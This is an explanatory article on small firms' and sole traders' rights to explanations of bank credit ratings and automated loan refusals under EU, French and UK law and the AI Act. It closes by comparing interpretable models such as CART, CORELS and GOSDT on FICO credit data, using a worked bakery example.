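The European Banking Authority's list doesn't include the reasons for a rating, so the bank could tell the bakery its grade, its risk band and the general type of model without mentioning the coverage ratio or the overdrawn days. US law does almost the opposite, requiring a bank to name the factors but letting it keep its own score secret. The Authority's list only gives examples, and the word "explain" in the regulation arguably requires more, since a grade on its own explains very little. But the Authority states that its answers aren't legally binding, so the bakery couldn't hold its bank to this one. In August 2026 it was still the only answer the Authority listed for Article 431.

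The list is also a poor match for what firms want to know. Most of the small firms that the researchers interviewed for the European Commission had little interest in their grade or the statistics behind it, but wanted to know which criteria the bank judged them by. None of the banks volunteered a rating, and many were reluctant to give one even on request, partly because they worried that applicants who knew too much about the model would abuse it.

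### The French and UK versions

French law comes closer to requiring reasons. Under *Article L313-12-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, as translated into English by French Business Law, a bank must on request give a firm both its rating and an explanation of the factors that led to it. Firms that already have a loan can ask too, so a French bakery could find out how its bank rates it before applying for another. The provision doesn't mention written explanations, but the bakery can ask for one under the EU regulation, which also applies in France.

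According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the rule began as the second article of a bill in the 2008–2009 session. The first article dealt with notice and reasons when banks cut a firm's credit. French lawmakers evidently saw explaining a rating as part of a bank's dealings with its borrowers, whereas the EU put it among rules on what banks publish.

Under the French provision, third parties may not request or receive the explanation. This stops a competitor from learning the bakery's grade. It also stops researchers from collecting explanations from banks to see whether firms with similar figures receive similar ones.

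The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU. The same wording is now in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It appears in paragraph 5 of *Article 431 Disclosure Requirements and Policies*, in force since January 2022.

Very small UK firms have had more practical help from an industry code. According to the European Commission's study, a bank that declined a firm with fewer than ten staff was supposed to give the main reason without being asked and mention the right to appeal. UK banks declined about 114,000 applications for credit in 2011–12, and firms appealed only 2,177 of these decisions, about 2%. Appeals succeeded in 39.5% of cases overall and in 61% of cases involving sums below £5,000. Firms with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so most of the other refusals may well have been sound, but these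 success rates gave refused firms good reason to ask questions.

### A rating is only part of the decision

The rating and the loan decision are separate steps, according to *Rating* (2010), a brochure from the Bundesverband deutscher Banken, the association of German private banks. A bank may decline a firm with a good rating because the loan is too large, the bank has already lent as much as it wants to that industry, or documents are missing. It may also lend to a poorly rated firm that offers enough collateral, meaning property the bank can sell if the firm defaults, although the collateral does not change the rating.

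Suppose the bakery had been overdrawn on only 3 days, giving it a risk of 5%, but the bank declined the loan because it had reached its lending limit for food businesses. The owner would then learn from an explanation of the rating why the bank considered the bakery a fairly low risk, but not why it refused the loan.

Refusals of this kind were common in Ireland. In central bank surveys cited in the European Commission's study, 52% of the reasons small firms gave for being refused were about the bank's policy, such as a decision to stop lending to an industry, and 42% were about the firm. The share for bank policy may be unusually high because Irish banks were still recovering from the financial crisis. Even so, an explanation limited to the rating could have left out many of these reasons.

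Five European banking associations agreed on a broader promise in June 2017, after talks with business organisations. Under their *High-level principles on feedback given by banks on declined SME credit applications*, banks explain the refusal itself on request, in clear language, and where relevant add information that could help the firm improve its application. Banks also tell small firms that they can ask for feedback, which the regulation does not require.

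The principles are voluntary, however, and cover only complete applications. They set no deadline beyond "a timely manner". The bank chooses how to deliver the feedback and can do so by phone, whereas the regulation lets the firm insist on a written explanation. The associations planned to review the principles after two years.

### Whether an automated score counts as a rating

The word "rating" is also a problem for firms like the bakery. The European Commission's study found that banks tend to rate larger companies, with some judgement from an analyst, but only score smaller ones, often automatically and with less data. If a score is not a rating, the duty does not cover the firms that a classifier is most likely to assess.

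An automated score can probably count as a rating. The 2006 directive defined a rating system in its *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, the conditions for banks that use their own ratings. The definition covers all the methods and IT systems that support the assignment of loans to "grades or pools", and doesn't mention an analyst. Under that definition, a bank that automatically puts the bakery in grade 8 has rated it. But banks without permission to use their own ratings apply weights fixed by the rules. Such a bank could argue that it made no rating decision, even if a classifier turned the bakery down.

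It is also unclear whether a sole trader can rely on the duty. The study recommended extending it to natural persons, which implies it did not already cover them. But sole traders have data protection rights, which companies lack.

### No test of accuracy and no clear remedy

Article 431 sets no deadline and no test of accuracy. It also lacks the US rule that a lender may not leave out a principal reason. Suppose the bank rated the bakery with gradient-boosted trees and then explained the rating from the small tree. The owner could argue that a wrong explanation doesn't satisfy the duty, but couldn't point to any rule on how closely the small tree must match the model that produced the rating.

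The sentence about costs could limit either what the bank may charge the firm or how much work the bank must do. Under the second reading, a firm that wants a small loan can expect a short explanation, and banks most often automate decisions on small loans. But a bank with a small decision tree would have little excuse for omitting details, because printing the branch of the tree that applied to the bakery takes almost no work.

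Enforcement of this duty is uncertain because the rest of Article 431 concerns information that banks publish about their own risks, mainly for investors. The UK version, for example, requires a senior manager to confirm in writing that the bank has made its public disclosures properly. The article names no body that a firm can complain to if the bank ignores its request, and it provides no compensation. Bank supervisors can act on breaches, but their main concern is whether banks are sound, and failing to explain a rating to a small business doesn't threaten a bank's soundness.

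In an EU country the bakery could sue, since the regulation applies directly, but it would have to persuade a judge that a disclosure rule gives an individual firm an enforceable right. Even if it won, it would only get a letter explaining its rating, not a loan, so few firms would think a lawsuit worth the cost.

There is no well-known fine or court ruling for failing to explain a rating. National authorities must publish final penalties for breaches of the regulation, as the European Banking Authority's *Publication of administrative penalties pursuant to Article 68 CRD* explains. But each authority publishes them on its own website, so a small fine could easily go unnoticed.

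### How often firms ask

The main evidence on the use of firms' right under the 2006 directive comes from the European Commission's study of business lending. The researchers held more than 200 interviews, including 44 with banks and 33 with small firms. They found no small firm that knew of the right. Nearly all the industry associations and most of the banking associations were also unaware of it at first.

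Banks and regulators saw few problems. Bulgarian banks said they informed all their clients of the right to an explanation of their rating, while the country's industry association said small firms generally did not know about it. In Hungary, hardly any firms used the right. Spain's regulator had no record of complaints and concluded that it didn't need to intervene. But a firm that doesn't know about a right won't complain when a bank ignores it, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that banks were complying.

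Other figures in the study suggest that many banks explained little. In a survey of mostly small and very small firms across Europe, 57% found it difficult or very difficult to get feedback from a bank. The firms volunteered for the survey panel and more than a third were Polish, so the figure is not reliable for Europe as a whole. In a separate Polish survey, firms reported receiving no reason for 15% of refusals in 2009 and 39% in 2011, even though Polish law entitled them to a written justification on request. Some of these firms may have forgotten the reason they received, and the researchers found that some firms reported receiving no reason when they disagreed with the one they were given.

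All these figures predate the binding duty, and awareness may have grown since 2014. If so, the regulation's wording contributed little to the increase, because it does not require banks to mention the right.

### What the bakery's bank could write

Suppose the bakery asks for an explanation after its refusal. Each of these replies would plausibly satisfy the rule beside it:

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
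| EU regulation or UK rule | "Your company is in grade 8 of 10, which means a default risk of 10% to 15%. We use a statistical model based on company finances and account history." |
| French law | "Your company is in grade 8 of 10. The factors behind this rating were its coverage ratio and the number of days its account was overdrawn." |
| 2017 principles | "We declined the loan because your company's coverage ratio is too low and its account was overdrawn too often. Applying for a smaller loan might help." |

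The first reply is the weakest, and it is debatable whether it explains the rating. The owner could not tell from it that 4 of the 14 overdrawn days belong to another company. The French reply at least shows the owner which records to check. The third reply gives the most useful advice, but it comes from a voluntary code, and the bank could give it by phone.

As in the US, the bank could add the tree's limits and the bakery's figures to its letter and send the same full letter in every country. If the bakery never asks for an explanation, the bank can send a one-line refusal without breaching the EU regulation, the French provision or the UK rule.

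## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment and applicants who are individuals

If the baker ran the bakery in her own name instead of through a company, she would have a much stronger right to an explanation in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people, so it doesn't cover a company's coverage ratio. But a sole trader and her business are the same person in law, so her coverage ratio and overdrawn days are personal data.

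Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a person review it.

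Article 15 of the GDPR lets an applicant who is an individual see the data the lender holds on her. If the decision was automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For almost seven years after the GDPR took effect in 2018, lawyers disagreed about how much a lender had to tell her.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, arose from a dispute over a phone contract rather than a business loan. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

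CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 a federal court found this explanation inadequate. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the firm had done enough.

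CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (an age band, for instance)

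The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

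The Vienna court sent six questions to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. It asked what "meaningful information" must contain, and whether CK must be told enough to contest the decision effectively and verify the explanation. It also asked what should happen if a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could keep a law that generally denied access to protect trade secrets.

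### What the applicant must learn

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. Its main argument was that the purpose of the explanation is to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets her understand which data the firm used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A complicated model doesn't excuse the firm from this duty. The Court suggested that a national court might accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

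The ruling gave CK less than the expert had proposed in one respect, because the formula on the expert's list would not be a sufficient explanation on its own. But it also went further than the expert by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain how its actual assessment of her had come out so differently from the score it had disclosed. The Court left the Vienna court to apply these principles, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

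Under the judgment, CK has a right to an explanation of what the firm did, but no automatic right to see the other people's scores that would let her check it. She can ask a court or the data protection authority to examine those scores. A sole trader who suspects her bank has given her a false explanation is in much the same position, because she can see her own data but not the model's results for anyone else.

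The baker's own data can still be very useful to her. The Court noted that the right to check this data comes from the opening words of Article 15 and is separate from the right to an explanation. If some of the overdrawn days recorded for her belong to someone else, she can find the error in her copy of the data and have it corrected, even if the bank explains its model badly.

The ruling arose in a consumer case, but it should also apply to sole traders, because the Court's reasoning depends on whether a firm used someone's personal data to make an automated decision about them, not on the purpose of the contract.

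Soon after the ruling, on 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for credit assessment firms that it expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, it said, and firms had to address the individual's own case. It would apply the ruling immediately and could impose fines.

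### Trade secrets

Under the ruling, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can no longer simply refuse to give it. The firm must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. This may lead to full or partial disclosure, but the person should be told something. The Court also found that Austria's law broke EU law, because it settled in advance a question that the authority or court must decide case by case.

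*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step. Credit agencies have long refused to disclose how much weight they give to each kind of data. People still can't demand the weights directly, but someone other than the agency now decides whether they may see them.

Banks that use small trees have some reason to worry about secrecy. The bakery's tree contains only three limits, and an explanation of the baker's refusal would reveal two of them. A young firm refused under the other declining leaf would learn the third, so the two applicants could reconstruct all the tree's tests by comparing letters. If the model consisted of hundreds of boosted trees, they would learn very little about it as a whole.

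A bank could make this argument to an authority but would probably have trouble winning. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Many bankers would guess that a coverage ratio of about 1.25 matters, so that limit may not count as secret. The authority would also have to make sure the baker still received a real explanation, and a decision from a model this small is hard to explain without mentioning the model's limits.

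### When the score is itself the decision

The phone company had refused CK the contract, but her dispute was with the firm that calculated her score. An earlier judgment, in case C-634/21 of 7 December 2023, shows why that firm owed her an explanation. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

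The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person scored. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained a proper explanation. The agency would not have owed her one, and the bank would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

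This helps a sole trader whose bank relies heavily on a personal score from a credit agency. She can ask the agency to explain the score and also ask the bank about its decision. But the agency's explanation would cover only the score. If the bank refused her mainly because of her overdrawn days, the agency wouldn't know that.

The judgment may also matter when a bank uses its own model and an officer approves the result, which is common in business lending. An officer who confirms nearly every refusal the model suggests is drawing strongly on its score, and it would be odd if the bank could avoid the GDPR's rules just by having the officer sign off. However, the SCHUFA case involved two separate firms, and one of the Court's main concerns was that splitting the scoring and the decision between them would leave the customer unprotected. That can't happen when one bank does both, so a bank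 could argue that an officer's involvement takes its decision outside Article 22, especially if the officer had read the baker's business plan.

### Would a decision tree satisfy the ruling?

Suppose the bank automatically refuses the baker a loan and she asks for an explanation. The bank could send her the whole tree as a table of four rows. The Court rejected complex formulas and step-by-step accounts because they are not concise and intelligible, but a four-row table arguably is both. The table would be the same for every applicant, though, so to satisfy the Austrian authority's reading the bank would have to add the baker's figures and mark the row that applied to her. If the tree had 300 leaves, sending only the table would not meet the Court's standard, however clearly the bank marked her row.

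The bank could instead send only her branch, which is that her coverage ratio was below 1.25 and she had more than 10 overdrawn days. This explanation is short, concerns her own case, and describes the procedure the bank applied. It is probably closer to what the Court had in mind. It omits the principle behind the refusal, but the bank could add one sentence explaining that it declines applicants when more than 8% of similar past borrowers defaulted.

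A branch is a less reliable guide to what would have changed the result. A baker with the same figures but only 1 year of trading would get an identical letter, yet the bank would still decline her if she raised her ratio, because she would move to the leaf for young firms. To say correctly how different data would have affected the result, the bank has to run the changed application through the whole tree.

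Long branches also cause a problem, because listing every test begins to look like the account of every step that the Court found inadequate. In a deep tree, an application might go through twelve tests, several of them on the same figure, such as whether the ratio is below 2.00, then below 1.50, then below 1.25. The bank can merge these three tests into the last one without losing anything, since any ratio below 1.25 is also below the other two limits. If eight or nine different factors remain, the bank will have to summarise further and risks leaving out something that mattered.

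A reply along these lines would probably satisfy the ruling:

> Our computer model declined your application because your coverage ratio was 1.10, which is below 1.25, and your account was overdrawn on 14 days in the past year, which is more than 10. Of our past borrowers with figures in these ranges, 12% defaulted. We decline applications when this share is above 8%. We would have approved the loan if your account had been overdrawn on 10 days or fewer. Because you have traded for 3 years, we would also have approved it if your coverage ratio had been 1.25 or more.

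The bank can't send this letter if it made the decision with gradient-boosted trees and uses the small tree only to write to applicants. The words "actually applied" rule that out, because the small tree played no part in the decision. The duty to explain a company's rating contains no comparable wording.

The ruling doesn't require a bank to use a decision tree. A bank with a boosted model can lower the baker's number of overdrawn days one at a time, rerun the model each time and report the number at which the refusal becomes an approval. That number is accurate for the model that made the decision, however complicated the model is. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, describes giving this kind of information as a good way to comply. (The title is a machine translation. The judgment doesn't forbid a firm to disclose its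 algorithm and, as the commentary itself explains, doesn't require it to either.) None of this shows whether such statements help applicants in practice.

The boosted model makes the procedure itself harder to explain. The Court said a national court "could" accept information about how different data would have changed the decision, so a bank that sends only one such statement is taking a risk. If the bank sends the baker only "With 9 overdrawn days we would have approved your loan", it leaves out the fact that the model also used her personal credit record.

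### Owners who guarantee a company's loan

If the bakery is a company and its owner guarantees the loan, the bank will usually check the owner's personal credit record. That record is personal data, so the owner can ask the bank and the credit agency for a copy and have errors corrected.

The owner's right to an explanation of the refusal is much less clear. That right depends on an automated decision that affects the owner legally or in a similarly serious way, and the bank refused the company, not the owner. An owner whose livelihood depends on the bakery could argue that the refusal affects them just as seriously. The bank would answer that the purpose of a limited company is to keep the business legally separate from its owner.

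The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle this, because it applies when a firm relies on a score to decide about a contract with the person scored. The loan would be a contract with the company, but the guarantee would be a contract with the owner. The owner would have a fairly good argument if the bank turned down the loan because the owner's score made the guarantee worthless, but a weak one if the score was one of twenty inputs to a model of the company's risk.

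### The EU AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a newer right to ask for an explanation of a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, here the bank, must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

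This right applies even if a human made the final decision, which is its main advantage over the GDPR for business applicants. A sole trader whose application went to an officer along with a score could use it without proving that the officer's role was a formality. However, Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes those intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how this works for businesses:

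| System or applicant | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| System that assesses only companies, from company data | No |
| Sole trader, assessed partly on personal finances | Yes |
| Owner of an unincorporated business, assessed only on business data | No |
| Owner who backs a company's loan | No, because the company is the main beneficiary |

The third row may apply to the baker, because the three facts that the bank's tree uses are all arguably business data. If the draft is right, the tree is not high-risk, so Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation. She would have that right if the bank added her personal credit card record to the model. The distinction makes no difference under the GDPR, because her business data are also personal data.

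This part of the draft also seems inconsistent with the paragraph before it, where sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity. A bank that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules could limit its model to business data. That might help applicants in other ways, since a late payment on a personal credit card would no longer lead the bank to refuse them a business loan.

The guidelines may change. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, says the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission apparently had not done so by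 early December.

DLA Piper adds that banks still find it difficult to tell which of their systems count as AI. A four-leaf decision tree that a computer derived from 4,000 past loans is a borderline case. Banks' models for calculating how much capital they need are usually outside the high-risk category, unless the bank also uses the same system to judge individual applicants' creditworthiness.

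### When Article 86 starts to apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general start date. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. National Law Review reports that the obligations for high-risk systems in credit assessment moved to 2 December 2027. But the amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

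On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that makes credit assessment systems high-risk is one of those postponed. Credit assessment systems may not legally count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, in which case Article 86 wouldn't apply to them before then. This second reading seems more likely to prevail, though the amending regulation doesn't address the question.

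Even after that date, many applicants may have to wait. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the rules began to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the baker's bank has used its model since 2025 and only corrects small errors in it, the bank could argue in 2029 that the Act still doesn't apply. Banks tend to rebuild their credit models as new data come in, so the exemption should gradually matter less. As of December 2026, a sole trader who wants an explanation should rely on the GDPR.

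### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions might also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to reduce the cost of complying with several digital laws. The changes to the AI Act's timetable came from a separate part of the same initiative. The Commission's proposal for the GDPR would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a lender can justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

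The EU has not adopted these changes, so Article 22 and the right to an explanation remain as they were when the Court of Justice decided CK's case. *AI* (noyb, 2026), an article by a privacy campaign group, reports that the member states approved amendments to the GDPR in October 2026, but the European Parliament must also agree to them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals on 17 November.

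The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applied from 20 November 2026, doesn't cover business loans.

### The UK's separate path

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A UK bank may now make an automated decision on a loan without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

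In exchange, the bank must provide safeguards. It has to tell a sole trader about the automated decision, let her comment on and contest it, and give her access to a human who can intervene. She can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. As in the EU, a company has none of these rights.

How good the UK explanation has to be is less certain. The Court of Justice decided both the SCHUFA case and CK's case after its judgments had stopped binding UK courts. A UK judge may still take them into account, and the baker's lawyer would cite them because the UK wording on meaningful information has the same origin. But the judge could decide that a UK bank may say less than an EU bank must.

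The UK act is clearer about officers who approve a model's results. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and in judging this the bank must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which includes credit scoring. If an officer spent ten seconds on the baker's file and accepted the score, the baker would have a good case that the decision was automated. She probably would not if the officer had phoned her about the overdrawn days before refusing the loan.

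## Rule lists and small trees tested on the FICO credit data

None of these laws requires a bank to use a decision tree, so most banks will choose one only if it costs them little money. The cost depends on how many more mistakes a model small enough to read makes than a larger one. The best-known test of this in lending is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a competition that the US credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. It used data on consumer credit, not business loans.

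### The data and the judging

FICO gave the entrants records of 10,459 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their home's value. The lines ranged from $5,000 to $150,000, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020). Each record had 23 characteristics from credit bureau files, such as the number of accounts in good standing. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years.

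*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that about 52% of the borrowers in the FICO data had trouble repaying. A program that predicted trouble for everyone would therefore have been right about 52% of the time. At the bakery's bank, only 178 of the 4,000 past loans defaulted, or 4.45%.

FICO also required some characteristics to work in one direction only. For example, a more recent missed payment could never improve an applicant's result.

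Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe the judging from the point of view of IBM, whose team won. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what each model had predicted. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. FICO never published the scores. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that this task did not require good explanations, because an unreadable program that made accurate predictions might have solved it. The judges were also experts, so the result is weak evidence of what the bakery's owner would understand.

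### The winning entries

FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. IBM's entry consisted of two rules, which *TED* (2018) gives in full. The model predicts that an applicant will repay if either rule fits, and predicts trouble for everyone else:

- The applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 70, and card debt of at most 63% of the credit limit.
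- The applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 76, and card debt of at most 78% of the limit.

Arya and colleagues report that these rules are 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. That is impressive for such a short set of rules, but they can penalize an applicant for having one more satisfactory account. An applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and card debt at 70% of the limit passes under the second rule. With 23 satisfactory accounts, only the first rule can apply, 70% is too much debt under that rule, and the model predicts trouble repaying. The bakery's tree creates a similar problem for young firms.

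The risk estimate is also a problem for explanations, since it is a ready-made score that summarises other credit data. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed it from the same dataset because it made explanations more opaque. A letter that gives a risk estimate below 76 as the reason for a refusal is faithful to the model, but the applicant can't tell from it what to fix. A bank has the same difficulty if its tree for business loans uses the owner's personal credit score.

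*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a readable model from Duke's team that is not a tree. The model sorts the 23 characteristics into ten groups, such as late payments. A small points table turns each group into a default risk, and a weighted sum of the ten risks gives the final risk. The team compared this model with others on FICO's data in ten rounds, each time training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest.

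| Model | Easy to read? | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's points model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| CART (a single tree) | If small | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| IBM's rule method | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. Except for IBM's method, the figures come from versions in which the team first split each characteristic into yes-or-no steps. Without that preparation, XGBoost reached only 70.9% and CART 70.2%, so preparing the data mattered about as much as the choice of model.

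Accuracy varied by about two points between rounds, so the top four models are effectively tied. The single tree and the rules are two to three points behind. IBM's ranking score looks too low, because a model that outputs only yes or no and is 71% accurate on evenly split data should score about 0.71. Such rules still rank applicants badly because they put everyone into two groups, so a bank that wanted to move its cut-off would have to fit new rules.

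Even the reasons from Duke's model need some editing before they can go into a letter. For one demonstration applicant, the model listed four main factors, including both an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less.

### How CART grows a tree

CART, a method from 1984, is still a common way to build a decision tree. It tries every available question on the past loans, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups.

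To compare questions, CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of loans that defaulted. The impurity is 0 if all loans ended the same way and has a maximum of 0.5, when half defaulted. For all 4,000 loans from the bakery's bank, *p* is 0.0445 and the impurity is 0.08504.

Now split the loans at a coverage ratio of 1.25. The 1,300 loans below it include 100 defaults, which gives an impurity of 0.14201. The 2,700 others include 78 defaults, which gives 0.05611. The average, weighted by the size of the groups, is (1,300 × 0.14201 + 2,700 × 0.05611) / 4,000 = 0.08403. Suppose that CART also tries two other questions:

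| Question | Loans with answer "yes" | Loans with answer "no" | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coverage ratio below 1.25? | 1,300 (100 defaults) | 2,700 (78 defaults) | 0.08403 |
| Did the owner pay a card late in the past year? | 1,200 (94 defaults) | 2,800 (84 defaults) | 0.08406 |
| Was the account overdrawn on more than 10 days? | 900 (74 defaults) | 3,100 (104 defaults) | 0.08421 |

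The coverage ratio gives the lowest impurity, so CART uses it for the first question. Within the group of 1,300, asking about overdrawn days lowers the impurity from 0.14201 to 0.13969, and that question comes next. CART stops when the groups become too small or further questions lower the impurity too little.

The coverage ratio ranked first by a very small margin. If the owner of one more defaulting firm had paid a card late, the second question would have scored 0.08401 and ranked first instead. The bank would then have had a different tree and different reasons to give applicants.

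CART is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best next step and never reconsiders it. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. They find that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of the tree. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly at the top and takes greedy steps further down. It runs over 100 times faster than methods that search for the best tree throughout, with almost no loss of accuracy.

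### How CORELS finds the best rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list for a set of past cases and proves that no better one exists. The best list is the one with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that keeps the list short. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including.

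This formula gives a useless answer when applied directly to data from the bakery's bank. Even in the riskiest leaf of the bank's tree, 88% of firms repaid, so "will repay" is the most accurate prediction in every leaf. The best list therefore has no rules and approves everyone, with an error rate of only 4.45%. FICO's data doesn't have this problem because about half of those borrowers had trouble repaying.

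The bank therefore has to weight errors by their cost. Angelino and colleagues mention that CORELS could do this but don't develop the idea. On the bakery bank's figures, approving a loan that defaults costs 46, and refusing a firm that would have repaid costs 4 in lost earnings. Approving everyone, including the 178 firms that default, costs 178 × 46 = 8,188. Under its actual rules, the bank approves 88 firms that default and refuses 710 that would have repaid, which costs 88 × 46 + 710 × 4 = 6,888.

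Suppose the penalty is 100 per rule. The same decisions fit into two rules and a default answer:

1. If the coverage ratio is below 1.25 and the firm had more than 10 overdrawn days, decline.
2. Otherwise, if the ratio is 1.25 or more and the firm has traded for under 2 years, decline.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The default answer carries no penalty, so the total is 6,888 + 200 = 7,088.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and stores the lowest total found so far. For each unfinished list, it calculates a minimum total, which is the cost of the errors its rules already make plus their penalties. Suppose the lowest total so far is 7,088 and a list begins "if the firm has traded for at least 1 year, approve". This rule fits 3,800 past loans, of which 160 defaulted, so the minimum is 160 × 46 + 100 = 7,460. Later rules can't reverse these approvals, because the first rule that fits decides,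 so CORELS can discard every list that begins this way. With 100 candidate rules and at most three rules per list, this one calculation eliminates 9,802 lists.

CORELS also skips rules that fit too few cases and keeps only the best order for each set of rules. In tests on thousands of records, mostly from criminal justice, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was best within about 10 minutes.

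The proof covers only the past cases, the candidate rules and the penalty that the bank chose. It can't show that the list will work on next year's applicants. The list can include a limit of 1.25 only if that limit was among the candidates.

Bayesian rule lists assign every list a probability by combining a prior that favors short lists with how well each list fits the data. The program moves between lists by small random changes and spends most of its time on the probable ones. Each rule comes with an estimated default risk, which is convenient for a bank that needs a score. But as Angelino and colleagues point out, these methods can't establish whether a list is the best or how far it is from the best.

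### How GOSDT finds the best small tree

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) presents GOSDT, which does for trees what CORELS does for rule lists. It adds a penalty for each leaf and compares whole trees instead of single splits. This matters because some splits help only when other questions follow. In the bakery's tree, for example, splitting the loans at a ratio of 1.25 produces groups with default risks of 7.7% and 2.9%. Both are below the 8% cut-off, so the bank would approve both groups and the split alone would save nothing.

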